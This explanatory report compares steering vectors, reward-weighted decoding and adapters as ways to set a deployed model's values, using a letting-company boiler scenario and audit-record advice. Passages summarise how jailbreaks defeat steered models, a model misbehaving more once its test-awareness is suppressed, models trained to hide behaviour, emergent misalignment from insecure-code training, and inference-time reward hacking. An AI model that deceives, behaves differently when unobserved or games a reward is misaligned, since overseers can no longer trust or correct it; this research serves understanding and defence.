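Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They drew 500 concepts for each of four model layers and built each vector from 144 examples. The steered model then answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 strengths. Half the instructions served to choose the best strength and half to score it. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept (C), for addressing the instruction (I) and for fluency (F), and the overall score was

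3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any part was zero. An answer full of the concept that ignores the question therefore earns nothing.

Prompting averaged 0.894 for producing a concept, compared with 0.615 for LoRA (a common type of adapter) and 0.239 for difference-of-means steering. Yet the same difference-of-means vectors were among the best tools for recognising a concept in a text, scoring 0.942 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a vector can identify a concept accurately and still be poor at producing it.

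Heyman and Vandeputte compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt, and found that the prompt changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The standard formula applies the same push at every token. Their replacement is h′ = h + a·λ(h)·v, where the strength λ(h) is computed from the activation h and is zero where no push is needed. They applied it at every layer and trained it to reproduce the activations that a successful prompt causes. The table gives AxBench scores at layer 20 for the other methods and at all layers for the new one.

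| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The new method did better because its answers contained more of the concept, but on the smaller model the answers were also noticeably less relevant. Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods on the persona traits "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating", at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. Across three models, ordinary difference-of-means vectors scored 29 to 35 out of 100, while prompts scored 72 to 96 and the new method scored 84 to 96. Combining steering with prompting can also help. Gemma-2-9B followed formatting instructions 86 per cent of the time with a prompt alone, and 93 per cent with a prompt and one of the trained vectors.

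Other work has changed parts of the ranking. Wu and colleagues had found poor steering with features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many candidate features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose better features and came close to the LoRA score, though still short of prompting. The ranking also depends on what the operator wants to change. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a method that loses to prompting on AxBench but beats it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tried. AxBench mostly tests whether a model can work a topic into its answers, so the tests of personality and truthfulness are closer to value setting.

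The broadest comparison so far favours prompting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the two Gemma models and combined eleven measures of damage, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to misuse. Every steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage. This included Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method, which again beat prompting on strength of expression. The result depends partly on giving all eleven measures equal weight, so a deployer that cares mainly about one of them might choose differently.

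Yang and colleagues also tested settings built from English examples on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, prompting kept all of its overall gain, while difference-of-means steering kept 46 per cent. Steered answers still included the concept about as often, but they were less fluent and less relevant. Tenants who write in another language could therefore get a worse service from the same vector.

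Steering has two practical advantages over prompting. Its strength can be adjusted continuously, and it may be harder for a user to override. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), vectors trained to suppress a concept withstood attacks through the user's text that defeated instructions in a prompt.

### Changes nobody aimed at

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released in 2025 as SteeringControl, measured what else moves when an operator steers. They applied five methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion weights. The targets were refusal of harmful requests (which they tried to remove), two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. After each intervention they tested the model on the other behaviours, using 18 datasets in all. They summarised the side effects as

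√( (1/n) Σ (y_steered − y)² ),

where y is the original score on a dataset and n is the number of datasets outside the target. Squaring the changes counts a shift in either direction and gives large shifts more weight.

Scores worsened most, by up to 76 per cent, on tests of social behaviour, which cover flattery, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations needlessly. Steering against hallucination also shifted the political opinions in the models' answers, to the left in Gemma-2-2B and to the right in Llama-3.1-8B. Across models, the shifts ranged from 28 per cent leftward to 25 per cent rightward. They were largest when the researchers switched off a filter that rejects vectors which disturb ordinary answers too much. Reasoning scores moved by less than 2 per cent on average, so a deployer that tests only reasoning would miss most of the damage.

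Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which adds the vector only when a prompt resembles those it was meant for. This usually reduced the side effects without removing them. It did worse on bias, because questions that test for bias look much like ordinary requests, so the vector was added too often. They suggest that the side effects may occur because models pack many concepts into overlapping directions, as with the calm and warning scores above, but their experiments do not establish this.

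A test of closely related behaviour can also be falsely reassuring. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They included examples of proper refusals when building the vectors so that the models would still refuse harmful requests. They then added 25 jailbreaks (texts written to get past a model's safeguards) to 100 harmful requests.

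A difference-of-means vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmless requests by 8 percentage points. Its safety score fell from 0.97 to 0.93 on plainly harmful requests and from 0.55 to 0.27 on harmful requests with a jailbreak attached. An operator who tested only plain requests would have missed the larger drop and approved this setting. Every method lowered that model's score on jailbreak requests, by 0.19 to 0.30, and the other three models showed smaller drops. Goyal and Daumé found that, in one model's activations, a jailbreak moves a harmful request close to the harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also acts on the disguised request.

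### Predicting whether it will work

An operator also needs to know whether a vector will have its intended effect on a given message. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models of up to 3 billion weights, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and a wide range of strengths. A judge model labelled the steering too weak if the concept was missing, successful if the answer was coherent and contained the concept, and too strong if the answer no longer addressed the prompt coherently. Human annotators largely agreed with these labels.

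Only 11 to 23 per cent of steering attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. These averages include many steering strengths that a careful operator would reject, so they understate what tuning can achieve. As strength rose, success first increased and then fell, and the useful range differed greatly between concepts and somewhat between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the effect from too weak to too strong. Surface features such as emojis were harder to steer than broader ones such as a caring persona, which is mildly encouraging for value setting.

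Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome early. Their program lets the steered model write up to six tokens, runs the same tokens through the unsteered model and compares the activations at several layers. A classifier built from decision trees uses the differences to predict which of the three outcomes will occur. For vectors built from differences of means, its F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1) averaged about 0.8 on concepts from its training data and about 0.7 on new ones.

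The classifier is reliable enough to make finding a suitable strength much less work, but too unreliable to be the only check on advice about a boiler. It predicts only whether the wanted concept will appear in a coherent answer, so a fluent, calming reply that leaves out the danger would count as a success.

### Steering to one person's preferences

If a steering vector can encode a value, an operator could keep a different vector for each user. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, Diaconescu (2026) tried this for toxicity, where people disagree about what is acceptable. The data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many backgrounds rated a model's replies.

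Diaconescu first built one shared vector from 200 pairs of preferred and rejected replies and added it at seven middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At strength 0.6, the gap in toxicity between the model's replies and the preferred ones shrank by 24 per cent. Almost all of the change was on sensitive or borderline topics, and scores on a general knowledge test stayed level. At strength 2.0, the text collapsed into repetition, and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model, rose from about 8 to more than 48,000.

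For individual users, Diaconescu combined four vectors, for toxicity, attacks on identity, profanity and threats, as v_u = Σ w_j·v_j, with the weights w_j derived from each person's past ratings. Steering with this personal vector raised the probability of the reply the person had preferred more than that of the rejected one in 59.9 per cent of cases, where chance is 50 per cent. The shared vector did so in 54.3 per cent, but with 197 cases the difference is within sampling error. The thesis therefore gives some evidence that steering can follow people's preferences, but little that a personal vector does better than a shared one.

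The software in the study inferred the weights from what people had disliked, without anyone setting a slider or approving a vector. Users with weak or conflicting preferences received hardly any steering. A real service built this way would set the model's values for people who might not know their ratings were being used for that.

### Who can steer

Developers can steer their own models, and anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can steer it too. Customers of a closed model can steer it only if the service offers a way to, so Goyal and Daumé consider prompting the most accessible and effective alternative for these customers.

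Developers have reported using steering in safety evaluations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes suppressing internal representations linked to the model's recognising that it was in a test, to see whether its good behaviour depended on that recognition. With some of these representations suppressed, the model misbehaved more often. Steering can also help outside investigators. Herbster and colleagues used an honesty vector on models that other researchers had trained to hide a particular behaviour, and it doubled the rate at which an investigation uncovered the behaviour.

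There are fewer examples from public products. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a demonstration in which researchers had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought the bridge into almost everything, and the company announced what it had done. Steering vectors were also among Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards, but those safeguards mainly limited a capability. Neither case shows a company steering the values of an everyday service, but customers could not rule out such steering from the replies alone.

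### A vector for calmer tenants

The letting company's current supplier gives it only a text field, so it can't use steering vectors. Suppose it moves to a model with downloadable weights and hires a contractor. The contractor collects 100 transcripts in which staff settled a tenant's worry and 100 in which they passed a complaint on. The contractor then computes the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets, and adds the resulting vector at a strength that makes the replies sound pleasant.

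The two sets of transcripts differ in more than tone. Staff probably settled worries about dripping taps themselves and referred complaints about gas to others, so the calm transcripts rarely mention danger. The subtraction captures that difference along with the intended one. The resulting vector makes the assistant more soothing and less likely to warn of danger, so the tenant with the faulty boiler gets a friendly reply that leaves out the risk.

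The company chose the aim, and the contractor chose the examples, the layer and the strength. Neither chose to reduce warnings, but either could have discovered this effect by running messages about gas, fire and electrical faults with the vector on and off. They had reason to run this test because of published work on side effects. The developer that released the weights cannot see or remove the vector. The tenant can ask the assistant to mention any danger, but the vector will still act on every token of the answer.

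Whoever runs the model can easily reverse the steering by setting a to zero, which restores the original behaviour from the next reply. Discovering that the vector needs removing is harder. A manager who reads "steer them away from formal complaints" in a prompt can object to it, but wouldn't be able to recognise that instruction in a file of 4,000 numbers.

### What to keep for an auditor

An auditor needs the vector and the exact version of the model it was built for, because the same vector can have a different effect in another model. The auditor also needs both the strength a and the length of the vector v, since doubling v and halving a gives the same result. Diaconescu's shared vector had an average length of 1.59 and worked best at strengths of 0.3 to 0.6, while one set of personal vectors averaged 0.059 and needed strengths of roughly 3.5 to 10. The record should also include the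 layers and tokens at which the software adds the vector, and any condition that switches it on.

The record should include both sets of source examples, the instructions that produced them, and the rule for discarding unsuitable ones. These are the closest thing to a readable statement of what the author wanted. An auditor can use them to rebuild the vector, check that it matches the one in use, and look for unintended differences between the sets, such as the missing gas complaints.

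The last item in the record is the off-target test results, including any failures. For the tenants' assistant, these tests should cover safety warnings, flattery, refusals under jailbreaks and the languages tenants use, each at the deployed steering strength and at zero. As with a prompt, the record should also include the date of each change and the name of the person who approved it.

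## Reward-weighted decoding

Reward-weighted decoding uses a reward model's scores to change which of an AI model's possible outputs the user receives, whereas a steering vector changes the AI model's activations.

### The rule

Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives reply y, and r(y) the score the reward model gives that reply. The new probability is

p_w(y) = p(y)·e^(w·r(y)) / Z,

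where w is the weight on the reward. Z is the sum of p(y)·e^(w·r(y)) over all possible replies, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the letting company uses a reward model that scores calmness, and the assistant can give only three replies to the tenant with the faulty boiler.

| Reply | Reward | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning to switch the boiler off | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
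| Calm warning to switch it off | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Reassurance with no warning | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At w = 1, the software multiplies the three original probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. It then divides each product by their total, 2.15.

The company would presumably prefer the calm warning. That reply becomes more likely at w = 1 and less likely at w = 2, while the average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06 to 1.59. A manager who watched only the reward would think the higher weight was an improvement.

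The weight w only has meaning relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling w. A reply that the original model almost never gives needs a very large reward to become common, although a suitably chosen reward can make one model imitate another.

### The same result as preference training

When developers train a model to earn a high reward, they usually add a penalty for departing from the original model, which helps it keep its other abilities. If q is the new model, they look for the q that maximises

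average reward − β·D(q‖p), where D(q‖p) = Σ q(y)·log(q(y)/p(y)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p and is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the size of the penalty. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the known solution, which is the rule above with w = 1/β.

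A short rearrangement shows why. Taking logarithms of the rule gives r(y) = β·log(p_w(y)/p(y)) + β·log Z. Putting this into the training objective turns it into

β·log Z − β·D(q‖p_w).

The first term is the same for every q, and the second is zero only when q equals p_w. In the boiler example with β = 1, the original model scores 0.5 on this objective. A model that always reassured the tenant would get the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The reweighted model scores 0.77, the highest possible.

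The same value judgement can therefore be applied during training or while the model serves tenants, and in the ideal case the tenant would get the same replies with the same probabilities either way. A deployer who applies it while the model is serving can also change w from one user to the next.

### Choosing between whole answers

Software can't apply the rule exactly to real text, so practical methods approximate it. To choose even one token correctly, the software would have to score every possible way of finishing the reply, as Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

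The simplest approximation is best-of-n. The language model writes n complete answers, the reward model scores them, and the software returns the one with the highest score. Here n does the work of the weight. Beirami and colleagues give the probability of returning reply y as

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n,

where F(y) is the probability that an ordinary reply scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores lower. With four drafts, the chance of the urgent warning falls to 0.6⁴, or 13 per cent. The calm warning has a 53 per cent chance and the empty reassurance 34 per cent.

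Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n−1)/n is an upper limit on the divergence between best-of-n and the original model. Many researchers had taken it to be the exact value. The limit is 0.64 for n = 4, where the true figure in the boiler example is 0.52, and 3.17 for n = 64. They also proved that a best-of-n answer outscores an ordinary one at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 80 per cent for n = 4.

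A low divergence suggests that the model has kept most of its abilities, but a particular kind of reply may still have changed a lot. In the boiler example, the urgent warning fell from 60 per cent to 13 per cent at a divergence of only 0.52.

A variant called soft best-of-n draws one of the n answers at random, favouring those with higher scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the gap between this method and the exact rule shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

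Both versions require generating n complete answers and scoring each one for every message. They don't require access to the model's internals, so a deployer that can only send text to a closed model can use them.

### Choosing token by token

Other methods apply the rule while the model writes. At each step, the software takes the most likely next tokens, scores the reply so far with each one added, and adjusts their probabilities accordingly. The deployer needs access to the model's token probabilities and must run a second model alongside the first.

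An unfinished answer is hard to score because "You should" can lead to a warning or to reassurance. A reward model trained on complete answers scores fragments badly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared three token-by-token methods. The strongest used a value model, which predicts the reward the finished answer will receive.

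In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a value model only at tokens where the language model's next-token prediction was uncertain. Results were usually best when they adjusted between 20 and 80 per cent of tokens. Adjusting about 20 per cent matched best-of-8 in most settings with roughly a quarter of the computation. When they adjusted every token, giving the value model more weight sometimes made the answers worse. They acknowledge that the value model may inherit biases from the reward model used to train it.

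Errors in the score also grow quickly, because the rule puts the score in an exponent. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) gives the worst case for a safety score between 0 and 1 that is wrong by up to 0.1. The probability of an outcome at one step can be off by about 5 percentage points at a weight of 1 and about 46 points at a weight of 10.

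Their alternative blocks any token whose predicted chance of leading to a safe answer is below a threshold c, and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. If the model answers every prompt safely 90 per cent of the time and c is 0.3, the filter changes at most 5 per cent of the answers that would have been safe anyway. That guarantee assumes perfect predictions, so Einbinder and colleagues also describe how to set c from a sample of safe answers. A deployer can explain such an error rate to an outsider more easily than a weight.

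A written principle can also replace a reward model. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs the language model with and without the principle in its prompt. The method gives a positive reward to tokens that the principle makes more likely, which amplifies the prompt's effect. A manager or an auditor can then read the sentence that the value comes from.

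### Several rewards and a safety budget

Deployers usually want more than one quality in a reply, and the simplest way to combine rewards is a weighted sum. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) does this for models that describe images. It uses one reward to discourage mentioning objects that are not in the picture and another to encourage mentioning those that are, and the user sets the balance between them. In an example from *MATO* (2026), a method for combining preferences, evidence had a weight of 0.2 and implications 0.8. The two scores began close together, but the implications score soon moved ahead and stayed there. Some methods run a separate expert model for each goal, which takes extra time and memory, as *Merge and Guide* (2025) points out.

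A company that gives calmness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 can't tell from those numbers how often its assistant will leave out a danger. Lagrangian reward augmentation, the method that Chittepu and colleagues introduced, starts from a limit on harm and works out the weight. It uses the combined reward

r(y) − λ·c(y),

where c(y) is a harm score from a separate cost model. The deployer sets a budget for the average harm, and the software looks for the smallest λ that keeps within it. As λ rises, average harm can only fall or stay level, so a simple search on a small set of prompts finds the value.

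In the boiler example, the reassurance with no warning gets a harm score of 1 and the other two replies get 0. If the company allows an average harm of 0.1 and w = 1, the smallest sufficient λ is about 1.55. The probability of the reassurance with no warning then falls from 0.34 without the budget to 0.10, while the urgent warning has a probability of 0.38 and the calm one 0.52.

The budget applies to the average over all prompts, which is a serious weakness for rare dangers. If one in a hundred tenant messages concerns a hazard, a budget of 0.01 would let the assistant omit the warning every time. The value of λ may also be wrong if tenants' messages differ from the prompts used to set it, and it is only approximate with token-by-token methods.

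Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on 1,024 prompts with a 3-billion-parameter model. When separate models scored helpfulness and harm, best-of-n with the calculated λ balanced the two better than the other methods that don't change the model's weights. Without the harm penalty, its answers were highly harmful. Safe RLHF, which trains the model under the same kind of constraint, did better than best-of-n. So although training and decoding are equivalent for the ideal solutions, practical versions can differ.

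Ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose AI judge, hardly changed with λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models, which suggests that it was mostly rating overall quality. A deployer that relied on one such judge could miss a change in safety.

### Gains, costs and side effects

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* compares several methods on Llama-3.1-8B. In its safety test, an attacker had already supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge and reasoning.

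| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Helpfulness score from an AI judge | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes per 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% | – |
| Token-by-token search | 43.1% | 8.12 | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 8.67 | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| The paper's own method | 26.2% | 8.75 | 54.0% | 367 |

The paper's own method calculates which token would raise the reward most and inserts it where the language model is uncertain. Its speed advantage depends on the task. On short conversational replies, it took 252 minutes, compared with 201 for best-of-64. The gains also depend on the models. With a smaller language model and a weaker reward model, best-of-64 reduced the rate of successful attacks only from 67.8 to 65.9 per cent.

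In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (AAAI 2026), Chang, Schnabel and colleagues measured unrequested changes in models' rewrites. They asked models to change a text's reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety or length. Their main test had 64 texts with 32 goals each. They represented each text as a point with four coordinates and measured the distance between the rewrite and the target. A separate side-effect score gave the proportion of the movement that was in directions the user had not asked for.

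Models often made a text more formal when asked only to make it harder to read. Llama-3.3-70B had a median score of 0.718 for such side effects, where 0 is ideal and 1 is worst. More detailed prompts helped models change the requested qualities by the right amount, but side effects stayed severe.

Best-of-4 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's median error to 0.404, better than the 0.429 that the much larger GPT-4.1 achieved with one answer. Each further doubling of the number of drafts lowered the median error by at most 0.031. In a simpler test with two qualities, reinforcement learning reduced the average error from 0.300 to 0.119, while best-of-128 reduced it only to 0.210. But best-of-128 slightly lowered the side-effect score, from 0.147 to 0.121, while the trained model's score was 0.160.

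Chang and colleagues obtained these results with an accurate scorer. They used fixed formulas for qualities such as reading difficulty to measure each draft's distance from the target, then picked the closest. A deployer selecting for honesty or reassurance has no such formula and must rely on a reward model that makes mistakes.

### Too much of an imperfect reward

When a reward model is flawed, choosing the highest-scoring of many answers favours those it has overrated. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the item most. They prove that, as selection gets stronger in best-of-n and similar methods, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once. In the typical bad case, quality improves at first and then declines while the reward keeps rising.

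Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline with a model of 3 billion weights and up to 512 drafts. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 drafts. On a varied set of hard reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent.

Their remedy lowers the score of unusual answers, on which the reward model is least reliable. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers, and used its prediction error to measure how unusual an answer was. With this penalty, accuracy at 512 drafts rose to 81.1 per cent on the mathematics problems and 11.0 per cent on the reasoning tasks. Selecting by the penalty alone gave 22.1 per cent on the reasoning tasks, so the reward model was reducing accuracy there.

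Another remedy is to stop increasing n or the reward weight before quality declines. Khalaf and colleagues treated one reward model as the true measure of quality and trained smaller ones on its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning either setting kept the quality of the selected responses near its peak. When a smaller model disagreed with the reference model throughout, the best weight was zero. Finding the best setting requires a sample of reliable judgements, which a deployer may have to pay experts to provide. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a variant that provably prevents the decline, but notes that it may be too conservative in practice.

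### Sixteen drafts for one tenant

The letting company can use best-of-n without changing suppliers. For each message, it requests 16 drafts, scores them with a reward model bought from a customer-service software firm, and sends the tenant the highest-scoring one. The software firm hired raters to compare replies about late parcels and hotel bookings and mark the one more likely to calm the customer. The letting company has never seen those comparisons or the instructions the raters received.

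In the earlier example with three possible replies, the language model on its own warns the tenant 90 per cent of the time. When the software selects one of 16 drafts, the tenant gets a warning only 19 per cent of the time. On average, more than 14 of the 16 drafts contain a warning, but the software usually discards them all.

The company chose the aim, the reward model and the number of drafts. The software firm chose the training examples and the question it put to the raters. The raters' judgements helped decide what a tenant read about a boiler, although no rater had considered a dangerous appliance. The developer's model usually produced a warning, so the developer has a good argument that the fault lay in the selection of drafts.

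The company could have found the problem by comparing one draft with 16 on a few messages about gas and fire. The software firm knew what its training data covered and could have warned customers against using the reward model for safety advice. The developer had less chance to foresee the harm, because it may have seen only repeated requests for drafts.

The company can see all the drafts and scores if it saves them. The tenant sees one fluent reply, which the model wrote in the usual way, and nothing in it shows that there were 15 other drafts. The company can end the selection at once by requesting a single draft. A tenant who asks directly about danger may change what the drafts contain, but the software will still choose the calmest one.

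### Keeping the rejected drafts

An auditor needs the exact version of the reward model and its training data, including the replies that raters compared, the instructions they received and a description of who they were. If the software firm will not release these, the company should note that in its record and include its own tests on messages like those its tenants send.

The record should also include every number that affects the selection, including n, the weights, the scale of each reward, and any harm budget, along with the prompts used to calculate λ. For token-by-token methods, it should also include the number of candidate tokens, the rule for when to intervene, and the value model.

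For each reply, the company should keep the rejected drafts and their scores, under the same access limits as its prompt records. Token-by-token methods produce no complete rejected drafts, so for these the company should keep the candidate tokens and their scores at each step.

An auditor can rank the 16 saved drafts again with a different weight or an added harm score, and see whether the tenant would have received a warning. This doesn't require running the language model again.

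## Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model. Its maker chooses examples of the wanted behaviour, and training software computes the weights from them.

### The low-rank formula

Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights. If x is the list going in and W is the grid, the result is Wx. Full retraining can change every number in W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, now the most common type of adapter, which keeps W fixed and uses

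W + (s/k)·BA

in its place. B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one, and their product is a grid the same size as W. The narrow dimension they share, k, is the rank, and s sets the scale.

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 weights, or about 0.4 per cent as many. A model contains many such matrices. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, has 224 that an adapter can modify.

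At rank 1, A is a single row of numbers and B is a single column. Suppose A is (1, −1), B is (3, 1) and the scale factor is 1. For the input (4, 1), the product of A and x is 3, so the adapter adds three times B, or (9, 3). For the input (2, 2), the product is 0 and the adapter adds nothing. The adapter therefore works like a steering vector whose strength depends on the text. Training sets both the direction, through B, and how the strength depends on the input, through A. An adapter of rank 8 has eight such pairs, each made of one row of A and one column of B.

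At the start of training, B contains only zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before. The software then adjusts A and B to make the example replies more likely. Hu and colleagues found that this method matched or beat full retraining on standard language tasks. Those tests measured how well the models learned the task and would not have detected a change in the models' values outside it.

### One model, many customers

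Adapters save a lot of storage. A full copy of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, took up 350 gigabytes, while an adapter for it could be as small as 35 megabytes. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 customised versions would need about 354 gigabytes with adapters and 35,000 gigabytes without them.

A company can therefore serve many customers from one copy of the model. Each request specifies an adapter, which the server fetches from memory or disk. It can process requests for different adapters together, because they share the multiplication by W and differ only in the small addition. *S-LoRA* (2023) described a system that served thousands of adapters from a single machine, and *LoRA Land* (2024) put 25 tuned models on one graphics processor for public use. According to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), cloud providers now keep hundreds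 of adapters across a cluster of servers. Tenants of two letting companies could send the same question to the same machine at once and get answers that reflect different values.

An operator can also merge an adapter into the model by computing W + (s/k)·BA once and saving the result. *Merge into a HuggingFace Model*, a guide from Thinking Machines, which sells model-training tools, describes the result as an ordinary model. It has no adapter file to list or switch off. Anyone who has the original weights can subtract them from the merged weights and recover the change, apart from rounding. A customer who receives only the merged model may not know that an adapter was used.

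### Where adapters come from

| Route | Who supplies the data | Who runs the training | Who can inspect the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fine-tuning service | The customer | The developer | The developer can examine the weights, and the customer can test the replies |
| Training on open weights | The customer | The customer, or a service it hires | The customer, and anyone who gets the file from it |
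| Shared public adapter | The publisher of the adapter | The publisher of the adapter | Anyone can examine the file, though perhaps not the data |
| Generation on demand | The person who writes the description or document | Nobody trains this adapter, but someone trained the generator | Whoever runs the generator can read the text and examine the weights |

Developers' fine-tuning services are convenient but leave the customer dependent on the developer. Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows customers how to upload examples. Google's platform then trains Gemini 3.5 Flash on them and hosts the tuned model. Google Cloud accepts up to 10 million text examples and offers adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

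OpenAI is closing its self-serve equivalent. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, newcomers lost access on 7 May 2026, customers who had not recently used a tuned model lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. A customer that finds a fault in its tuned model after the January cutoff can stop using it but cannot train a corrected version on that service.

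When a model's weights are open, the customer can keep the adapter. Thinking Machines published the full weights of its own model, Inkling, in July 2026 and offers it for tuning on its Tinker service, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights* explains how customers can download the weights they train. Its *Convert to PEFT LoRA Adapter* shows the files for a model with 4 billion weights. One file of 146 megabytes holds the matrices, and a short text file names the base model, the rank and the scale. Neither file contains the training examples.

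Public adapters are free to download, but many are defective. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, sampled 80 from public collections and checked whether each adapter's stated base model exactly matched the model it was meant for, and whether the adapter changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Only 7.5 per cent passed both checks. Of those that would load, 66 per cent had the wrong base. One adapter offered for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3, and it changed the newer model's output in meaningless ways. Another, advertised for programming, did almost nothing. An adapter can pass both checks and still be harmful, because neither tests the model's behaviour.

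A hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another, can turn a written description into an adapter in a single pass, without a training run, as *Parametric Skills* (2026) describes. *LatentSkill* (2026) reviews several such systems, including Text-to-LoRA, which starts from a task description, and Doc-to-LoRA, which starts from a document. *vSFT* (2026) notes that people can store and edit these adapters as ordinary text. It also uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights while the agent works, in response to a supervisor's spoken or written comments. An auditor could read the comments, but would need the hypernetwork to find out how they changed the weights.

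### Narrow training, wide effects

A small training run can change far more than its examples cover. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that harmless examples could also weaken it (recounted in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026).

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the often-quoted 20 per cent rate of misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On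 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Two comparison models help explain the result. One was trained on secure code written for the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Betley's team suggested that the model generalises from the apparent intention behind an answer as well as from its content.

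Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and got the same result. They also repeated it on 12 open models, training a rank-32 adapter twice for each. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times, and three others did once. These figures include only the damage beyond what training on secure code caused, so they leave out any general weakening common to both kinds of training, which a deployer's customers would also experience.

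Smaller models can also become misaligned when the data is different. Herbster and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion weights on risky financial advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 32 billion weights on human answers from an online chemistry forum. The answers that readers had voted down caused more misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some, so a company can't assume that respectable data is safe.

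*What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters first tried fairly simple adapter training. The models got better at the target tasks, but their other abilities got worse.

### Stopping early and other remedies

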